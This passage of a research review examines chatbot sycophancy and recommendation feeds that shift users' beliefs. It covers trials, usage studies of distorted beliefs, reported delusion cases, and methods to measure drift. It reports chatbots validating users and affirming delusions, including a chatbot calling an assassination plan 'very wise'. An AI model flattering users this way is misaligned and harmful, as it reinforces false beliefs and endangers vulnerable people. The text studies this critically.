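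This pattern is the opposite of sycophancy, because people moved towards the model's position rather than a stronger version of their own. The same chatbot could agree with a user about her quarrel with her sister and also draw her towards its view of a policy she has hardly thought about.

### Whether the effects add up

All these effects come from one sitting, so they don't show whether repeated conversations move people further.

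The longest experiment on sycophancy covered here is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots, all based on GPT-4o, kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any effect that built up across conversations had to come from changes in the person.

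| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

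(Differences are in standard deviations.)

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.20, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time. Average satisfaction on the 7-point scale was 5.51 for the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 for the neutral one.

The greater inclination to ask the chatbot appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, which looks more like a one-time shift than an effect that accumulates with each conversation. Of the measures taken in individual sessions, only how well people felt the chatbot understood them rose, and it rose faster with the sycophantic version. People's certainty in their own perspectives stayed flat or fell slightly, and it was no higher than with the neutral chatbot. The trial also found no significant sign of the inflated self-image that Rathje and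 colleagues had found after brief conversations.

However, the null results can't exclude a slow drift. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.15 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Adjusting for people's initial scores would narrow it somewhat. The result for intellectual humility is compatible with no change, but also with a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations over 12 conversations. If that loss kept growing at the same rate, four conversations a week would produce a very large loss of about 2.4 standard deviations in a year. Three weeks is too short to tell these possibilities apart. The last survey came at the end of the trial, so we also don't know whether the significant effects faded once people stopped using the chatbot.

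Usage records cover far more conversations than experiments do but provide weaker evidence about causes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify the conversations without showing the text to researchers.

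About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048%. The researchers regard their figures for actual distortion as lower bounds, because users may not notice that they have changed or may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

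The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that called every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. They sorted these into groups, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users usually sought it out and built on it, and the chatbot contributed more often by validating what they said than by making things up. This looks like reinforcement, but the sample can't show how often a chatbot's agreement leads to escalation, because it includes only conversations that became at least moderately worrying. A conversation in which a user raised a strange idea and then dropped it might not have qualified.

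Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have been leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more. The study also rates each conversation separately and doesn't follow people from one to the next, so the rise doesn't show that individual users were drifting. Someone gradually changed by fifty mildly flattering conversations wouldn't stand out in these data.

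### Reported cases of delusion

The most alarming evidence that chatbots' effects on belief accumulate comes from people who developed or acted on delusions during months of chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler (2026) write in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that there is no systematic empirical research on this yet, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries.

Nielsen and Osler list four of the best-known cases. Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a chatbot on the companion app Replika called his plan "very wise". In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him. The other two are teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and the descriptions of their cases don't mention a delusion. This illustrates one of Nielsen and Osler's objections to the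 term "AI psychosis", that people apply it to very different things, including the worsening of an existing illness. The only cases here with a statistical analysis are those of the 19 people whose chat logs Mehta and colleagues studied, and these people don't represent chatbot users in general.

Nobody can calculate a rate from such cases without knowing how many similar people used chatbots and stayed well, and how many cases went unreported. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures cited by Conlon and Schwardmann. If one person in 10,000 developed a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 90,000 weekly ChatGPT users a year, and many of them would probably discuss the delusion with ChatGPT. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of disturbing transcripts even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

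The usage data don't supply the missing rate. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But one person may account for many of these conversations, and the estimate covers the potential for distorted beliefs rather than diagnosed cases.

Establishing a cause is equally hard. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use could be a symptom. The chatbot could also make an existing delusion worse without having started it. A transcript in which a chatbot endorses a delusion is a good reason to fix the chatbot, but it can't show what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

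### How training can make a chatbot agreeable

Chatbots can encourage these changes even if their developers don't want them to. A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes sycophancy as "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses".

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and raters slightly prefer the answer that says she was right. RLHF then makes such answers more common. The training signal is based on how good the answer seemed at the time, and nobody records whether the woman calls her sister the next week or what she then thinks of her.

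There is some evidence that agreement seems better to people at the time. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were more likely to come back. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also tested a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers higher, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more disempowerment potential. They note that users' ratings might also reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

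Preference training may not be the whole explanation. Batista and Griffiths list three other possibilities:

- A model may interpret a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it.
- It may continue the conversation in a way that fits what the user has already said, because it originally learned to predict likely text.
- A user's stated opinion may override what the model has learned, in the deeper layers of the network.

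If these are important, better raters would reduce sycophancy without eliminating it. Developers now also often train models on examples generated from written principles, alongside human ratings. And raters don't always prefer agreement, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher for most factual errors.

Researchers also disagree about whether users will push chatbots to become more sycophantic. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one.

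The alternatives were different, though. Ibrahim and colleagues had removed approving language from their neutral chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was already fairly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may like about as much agreement as current models give them. If so, competition for users would keep sycophancy roughly where it is, and any drift it causes would continue at its present rate.

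## Experiments on how recommendation feeds change people

A feed influences people mainly through which posts it puts first, so researchers can test this influence by changing the order and then surveying users. The usual comparison is a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. This removes the effect of ranking, but the posts themselves can still influence users.

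### What engagement ranking selects

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined which tweets the ranking selected in February of that year. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

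The political tweets picked by the algorithm were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile towards the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its tweets in general were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. After reading the political tweets it picked, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted would have reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

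This study comes close to measuring the covariance between score and effect directly. The ranking favours tweets that people are likely to engage with, and these tend to make readers feel worse about the other party. This pushes left- and right-leaning users apart, each towards their own side. But users rated each tweet as they read it, with tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds mixed together, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a month of using the ranked feed would leave someone more hostile than a month of using the chronological one.

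### A week with more or less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed people's feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants used X in a browser for ten days. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

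The researchers measured participants' warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer survey the day after the experiment.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth while using the feed | Warmth the day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.6 | −2.5 |

(All figures are differences from the control groups, and all four effects on warmth are statistically significant.)

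The shift had a clear direction and didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The cut was about four times as large as the increase but had an effect of similar size. This may be chance, because the confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the cut).

Piccardi and colleagues note that these effects equal about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The effects can't have been adding up at two degrees a week for long, because a year at that rate would use up the whole scale, and the comparison implies that Americans' feelings have cooled by only about 0.7 degrees a year. The control group had presumably been seeing hostile posts long before the study started. Two degrees may therefore be roughly the whole effect of these posts, which people had reached well before the study and partly recovered from within a week.

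The surveys inside the feed support the same conclusion. If warmth had changed by the same amount every day, the final effect would have been about twice the average over the week, or 6.5 degrees with fewer hostile posts and 5.1 with more. The actual final effects were less than half these sizes. This isn't decisive, because those surveys also captured passing reactions to posts people had just read.

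Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4, and seeing more raised them by similar amounts. Neither effect appeared in the final survey, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that the emotions were short-lived. But in that survey, people were instead asked how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week, on a five-point scale, which may have been too coarse to detect the effects.

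### Switching the algorithm on and off

For several years, the best-known experiments on feeds suggested that ranking had no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment on Facebook changed how much people saw from like-minded sources, and this didn't affect polarisation either.

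Gauthier and colleagues point out that all the users in the main Meta experiment had already been using the ranked feed. If it had changed them early on and the change had lasted, switching it off would not reveal that change. The researchers therefore tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on as well as off, in an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of their 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

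| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, all questions combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
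| Conservative activists among the accounts followed | +0.18* | −0.01 |

(Differences are in standard deviations compared with people who stayed on their original feed. An asterisk marks statistical significance.)

In this experiment, the shift in opinion had a common direction. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed a larger share of conservative posts, by 2.9 percentage points, and of liberal posts, by 1.0. It also showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, so the average shift came mostly from Republicans and independents.

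The algorithm's political lean may come from engagement, since the posts it showed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. It may also reflect the platform owner's preferences. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on those preferences, but they also cite a study that found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different ownership.

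Switching the algorithm off for seven weeks did not move people's opinions back. From the reported p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the combined measure runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.06, while a full reversal of the shift among people who switched the algorithm on would have been −0.12. One reason is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. Part of the shift therefore persisted through the accounts people followed, and their opinions might have drifted back if someone had cleared those lists of accounts.

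That is still an inference, because nobody switched the algorithm on for one group, switched it off again and later surveyed the same people. People who originally chose the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain some of the difference.

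The study also provides little evidence about whether the shift grows over time. Long-standing users who stayed on the algorithm didn't move further right than those who left it. This doesn't rule out growth, because both groups saw about the same share of conservative posts afterwards and could have kept drifting right together. Users were surveyed only once after the start, so the shift among new users could have happened in the first week or built up over all seven.

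Milli and colleagues found that X's algorithm picked tweets that made people feel worse about the other party. In a study a few months later, seven weeks of X's algorithm produced no measurable change in partisanship and hostility, with a confidence interval that excludes shifts of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The samples differ, and X may have changed its algorithm in between. Still, these results are what we would expect if the algorithm consistently pushed people in one direction but the effect of each push wore off before the next ones could add to it.

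Experiments in which people leave a platform have found larger effects than experiments that change only the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues report that, in a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Leaving removes the accounts people see as well as the ranking, so much of a feed's influence may come from the average effect of the posts available on it.

### How people learn to ignore advertisements

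Search companies can record the clicks of millions of people every day, so they can detect slow changes much more easily than political surveys, which usually measure each person only once or twice. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used Google's search ads to study *ads blindness*, a learned tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*.

Researchers had to separate what people had learned from their immediate response to the ads. Suppose one group sees poor ads for ten weeks and clicks 3.0% of them, while a control group sees good ads and clicks 4.0%. Part of that gap exists because anybody would click poor ads less often. One solution is to show both groups the same good ads afterwards. If the first group now clicks 3.7% and the control group still clicks 4.0%, the remaining gap of 0.3 percentage points is the effect of what the first group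 learned.

The first method gives a result only at the end, and people may start to unlearn the habit while the researchers are measuring it. The second method therefore uses a fresh random sample of users each day, who see the poor ads on that day only. If these users click 3.3% of the poor ads and the long-exposed group clicks 3.0%, the difference is again 0.3 percentage points. Both groups see the same kind of ads on the same day, so only their past experience differs. Repeating the comparison every day shows how the learned change grows.

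Hohnhold and colleagues found that people became less willing to click ads after seeing poor ones and more willing after seeing good ones. Ad quality included both the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. The change built up gradually and then levelled off, following the same kind of curve as a constant push against a restoring force. The real effect was probably larger than the measured one, because the researchers identified users by browser cookies, and people who deleted their cookies dropped out of their group.

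This is good evidence that the way a system ranks and selects items can slowly change people in a consistent direction. But the change is modest and specific. Learning that ads are rarely worth a click is a reasonable response to bad ads, and we can't infer from it how fast political beliefs or tastes would change.

It also shows how an incidental shift can become a target. Google used these measurements to predict long-term effects from short-term ones, gave ad quality more weight in its auction, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. From then on, Google chose its policy partly for its effect on users' willingness to click. This is a shaping incentive by the causal definition, and in this case it led to fewer, better ads.

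### Explaining the null results

The largest set of null results on video comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed.

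A fourth experiment tested the idea of a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. People watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, who watched for about 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and, in two groups, how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions. The only two significant effects on policy opinions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved right by 0.03, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved right by 0.05. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than constant ones.

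One explanation is that the treatment was too short, but Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research. They reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments found effects, but they typically compared people who saw a message with people who didn't, whereas both groups here saw a mixture. The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Over four choices, that is a difference of about a quarter to half a video per person. A stronger test compared people whose first videos came from opposite sides. The first video did move moderates' opinions slightly when slanted recommendations followed it.

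The null results also don't rule out small shifts that add up over many sessions. The first three experiments could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have missed a shift of 0.005 per session. If these shifts didn't fade or reverse, 100 sessions would move people halfway across the scale.

But short exposure can't be the whole explanation, because some longer trials also found no effect on attitudes. The seven weeks on X left hostility unchanged. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

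A restoring force would explain why pushes with detectable immediate effects have so little lasting effect. The evidence suggests that its strength depends on what is pushed. Anger seems to fade within days at most. Changes in feelings about the other party lasted at least until the day after a week's treatment, but they can't have kept accumulating at the same rate for long. Changes in opinions about current issues and in the accounts people follow may last for many weeks. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

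Recommenders can also steer people away from extreme content. Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos on YouTube led to slightly more moderate recommendations. They cite another study in which automated accounts started with the viewing histories of real users. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting that history. In that study, the reinforcement that drives runaway drift in simulations was weak or absent. The evidence is mixed, though, since other audits with automated accounts found a small rise in extremity as the accounts followed more recommendations.

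The effects may also be real but too small for outside researchers to detect. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many people. For the largest experiment by Liu and colleagues, that means about 43,000 people instead of 2,715. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting the people they did and suspect they were close to the limit of how many they could get. A platform could easily run a test that large, as Google did with ads.

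A few people could also change a lot without moving the average much. If 1% of viewers moved by half the scale and everyone else stayed the same, the average would move by 0.005 of the scale, too little for any of these experiments to have detected. Liu and colleagues found no sign that effects differed by age, education, political interest or use of YouTube, but they say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group.

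Self-selection makes it harder to find the people a feed could influence. Research reviewed by Liu and colleagues suggests that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, and that they already hold similar views. In their own experiments, liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. The people who see the most one-sided content may therefore already hold views that it can't shift much further, while the people it could influence may avoid it. Only randomly assigning feeds can separate a feed's influence from people's existing tastes, and even then the result is an average over people who use the feed in different ways.

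Some of these changes to feeds may also have no effect on attitudes. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect. That fits the null results from Facebook and the YouTube-like site, and the positive result from Piccardi and colleagues. It fits the X experiment less well, because the algorithm there shifted opinions but not hostility. Results may also differ between platforms and years. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

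No single explanation accounts for all the null results. The small difference between the two versions is the most likely reason for most of the null results on the YouTube-like site, and a restoring force is the most likely reason that hostility didn't rise on X. Lasting effects of earlier exposure may plausibly explain the null results in the Meta experiments, but this is unproven because those experiments had no group that was new to the algorithm.

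### Whether the shifts were incidental

These studies provide much better evidence about the direction of a shift than about whether the system gained from it. X's algorithm looks myopic because it scores each post by the engagement it is likely to get. But platforms retrain their models and choose among versions of them, sometimes based on long-term results, and they can change the algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers. The shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured may therefore not have been incidental for the company, even if each ranking decision was myopic.

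The researchers' own feeds avoid this problem. The extension moved hostile posts up or down by a fixed rule, and neither it nor the slanted recommendations on the YouTube-like site were rewarded for how users felt. The extension shows that a fixed rule with no incentive to change people can still move them in a consistent direction. But its designers chose that direction, so the result doesn't establish that a rule built for engagement would push the same way.

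The tweet ratings suggest that a feed ranked by engagement would show people more hostility, but the engagement data from Piccardi and colleagues are less clear. Political posts on X attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement would then increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

The same data allow a rough check on whether a platform would benefit from making its users more hostile. Seeing more hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people opened X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and shared. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in their control group, and those who saw fewer liked 4.2%, compared with 5.0% in theirs. Neither difference was significant, but in both comparisons the group that saw more hostility liked more posts,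 which would give a platform a reason to keep it. A week is too short to show whether more hostile users become more loyal.

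## Measuring and reducing unintended drift

Removing a shaping incentive does not stop incidental drift, so a company that wants to protect its users from drift has to measure it. Suppose a woman rates the danger in her city at 50 when she starts using a feed and at 54 a year later. Her rating would have risen to 52 with random recommendations and fallen to 49 with no feed. The feed has then moved her rating by 4, 2 or 5 points, depending on whether the baseline is her starting rating, random recommendations or no feed.

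### Three baselines

Her starting state is the easiest baseline to record. But she may have moved to a rougher street during the year, and comparing her with this baseline would attribute the effect of the move to the feed and count it as harm. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues call using this baseline a "very crude" proposal, because people change anyway and nobody wants a system that actively keeps their preferences static.

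Serving someone's old preferences doesn't reliably keep that person unchanged, either. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him into a poet's life, which he is averse to once he lives it.

The 2022 paper uses a random recommender as a substitute for an ideal baseline, a user who can see all the content there is and has full control over how her tastes develop. No such user exists, but random recommendations at least take away the system's power to choose. However, a random feed has a drift of its own, the pool's average effect $\bar{e}$, and in the paper's simulation it pulled users towards the opposite peak from the other policies. If most of the videos in the pool are alarming, the resulting fear counts as natural under this baseline. Real people would probably also spend less time on a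 random feed, so a comparison would mix the effect of ranking with the effect of using the feed less.

Comparing a person with the system to the same person without it comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by influence, but nobody can observe both. Comparing randomly chosen groups solves only part of this problem. Taking a feed away from a long-time user doesn't show what she would be like if she had never joined, as the experiment on X illustrated. She will also fill the time with something else, perhaps television news, which may push her too. For a chatbot, it isn't clear whether the alternative is silence, a search engine or a friend. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

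The best baseline depends on the decision it will inform. A company choosing between two ways of ranking posts needs a random or chronological feed for comparison, while a company deciding whether people should use the product at all needs a group that doesn't use it. People's starting state is a poor baseline on its own, but researchers should record it because it makes the other comparisons more precise and shows whether people are becoming less alike.

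### Preferences about preferences

None of these baselines distinguishes a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal analysis can't make this distinction, and that a system has to learn what users think of their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. If a feed full of recipes gave him the taste, it would have changed him in a way he wanted. Someone else may enjoy a certain kind of film and wish she didn't, so a feed that strengthened that taste would do her a disservice.

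People also care how their preferences change, and most are happy to change by learning something but unhappy to change by being manipulated. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose telling a recommender's users how an item is likely to affect them and asking whether they are comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them reject those preferences.

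Asking users in advance works better for large effects than for drift. A user has no reason to object to one video that moves a rating by 0.01 points, so the system would have to ask about a year of such videos, and it would need to know how they affect people over that time.

Preferences about preferences can also shift, which is a more basic difficulty. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could target preferences about preferences, and so make the change in ordinary preferences legitimate. They don't know how easy that would be.

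Incidental drift can have the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose a man is ashamed of enjoying gambling videos, and a year of watching them makes him enjoy them more and feel less ashamed. If researchers survey him afterwards, he will approve of the change. They could guard against this by recording his wishes about his own tastes at the start and measuring how those wishes change, along with the other outcomes. If those wishes shift more among users than in a comparison group, the users' later approval is weak evidence that the drift was welcome.

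### How many people it takes

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $\delta$ is the shift. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, that is $16/0.0025 = 6{,}400$ people per group. A shift of this size would take a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

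If one group is very large, such as everyone who uses the ordinary product, its average has almost no sampling error, and the other group can be half as large as it would need to be if the two groups were the same size.

| Shift (standard deviations) | People in each of two equal groups | People in one group compared with millions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
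| 0.0005 | 64 million | 32 million |

If one in twenty people answers the survey, getting 6,400 answers per group requires 128,000 invitations per group, and the people who reply may not be typical. Also surveying people at the start greatly reduces the number needed. If their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance, and about 2,300 people per group are enough.

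Asking each person more often helps much less than asking more people. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, twenty answers from that person carry about as much information as one answer each from two people. Zhou and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore this correlation run tests that are too small. In their website example, an analyst who treats every session as independent would calculate that 1,440 sessions are enough. When repeat visits are taken into account, the test needs nearly 4,000 sessions from 949 users.

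An agreeable chatbot may also push people's views apart without changing the average. The same formula can measure this if researchers count each person's shift as positive when it goes further in the direction she already leaned. They still need the comparison group, because people who give unusually extreme answers at the start tend to give milder ones later in both groups.

### Short tests and long holdouts

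A test of single conversations has to detect the effect in the bottom row of the table. If 100 conversations move people by 0.05 standard deviations in total and each contributes equally, one conversation moves them by 0.0005. Detecting that shift takes 10,000 times as many people as detecting the total shift after all 100 conversations.

Some tests can't detect drift, no matter how large the tests are. If a company chooses between two chatbot versions afresh for each conversation, every user talks to both and brings their accumulated effects into the next conversation. Comparing the conversations then reveals the immediate difference between the versions but not the lasting one, which affects both sides of the comparison equally.

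A *holdout group* solves this by keeping the same randomly chosen people on one version for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about such tests. Experiments typically last three days to three months, although at least seven platforms have run some single-feature tests for longer.

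The experts mostly agreed that running a test for longer rarely changes whether the measured effect is positive or negative. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Content quality is one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

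Short tests get the size of an effect wrong more often than its direction. Sigerson and colleagues report that, on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, about 15% of it has appeared after one week, and detecting that takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, kept almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora in nine groups with different amounts of advertising. After 21 months, the effect on listening was about three times what a month-long test would have suggested.

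A long test can also produce a reassuring result. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied a nine-year experiment in which a random group of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. Across 53,083 people, it found no significant difference in how much people who saw ads and people who didn't valued Facebook.

But all these tests measured activity or the value people put on a service. The same design would work for beliefs, with surveys at the start, during the test and afterward. Switching both groups to the same feed at the end would show whether any shift lasts, as a similar switch did in Google's study of ads.

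Some weaknesses of this design would remain even with a larger sample. Companies keep updating the feed that one of the groups receives, and an algorithm that learns from its users changes even without updates, so the measured effect may come from a series of policies. Measuring the drift caused by a fixed policy requires a frozen copy of the algorithm. People who dislike what a feed does to them may also leave before the final survey. Finally, people in the two groups talk to each other. If feed users pass their fears on to friends in the holdout group, both groups shift and the difference between them understates the drift. Assigning whole towns or circles of friends to one version would reduce this problem, but the test would have to be much larger.

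A holdout can also be hard on the people in it. Facebook's test left its group with less protection from clickbait for two years.

### Changing what the system favours

For a feed, the most direct remedy is to change the display weights $w$ until they no longer covary with the items' effects $e$.

A feed could remove drift by subtracting from each item's score the part predicted by the item's effect on people. Suppose the feed shows the best of 100 candidates, and that scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. In standard units, the adjusted score is $s - \rho e$, where $s$ is the original score and $e$ is the effect. The adjusted score has no correlation with the effect, and choosing by it multiplies the feed's advantage over random display by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At a correlation of 0.1, this reduces the advantage by only 0.5%. Removing ten unrelated kinds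 of drift, each with a correlation of 0.1, reduces it by about 5%, while removing a single kind with a correlation of 0.9 lowers it by 56%.

Weak correlations are therefore easy to remove, although they can produce considerable drift in a selective feed. Estimating $e$ is harder. A company can't measure an effect of a hundredth of a point for every video, so it would have to estimate effects for broad types of content, and the feed could still select harmful items within a type. Removing the covariance also does not change $\bar{e}$.

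In the week-long experiment on X, moving hostile posts down the feed made users warmer towards the other party. This is the best evidence that changing the weights changes people. Evidence on whether such changes hurt platforms is mildly encouraging. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the holdout group's after three months.

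A system that keeps learning can undo a remedy or change its effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a campaign a platform ran to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, reallocated content in people's feeds and made the platform more engaging, which was not the aim. A test of new weights should therefore leave the learning system running and continue after the first results look good.

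### Penalties and constraints

Designers can penalise a policy for moving people away from a path that the designers trust, instead of adjusting weights item by item. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, this penalty protected users' tastes but reduced the far-sighted policy's engagement by 30%.

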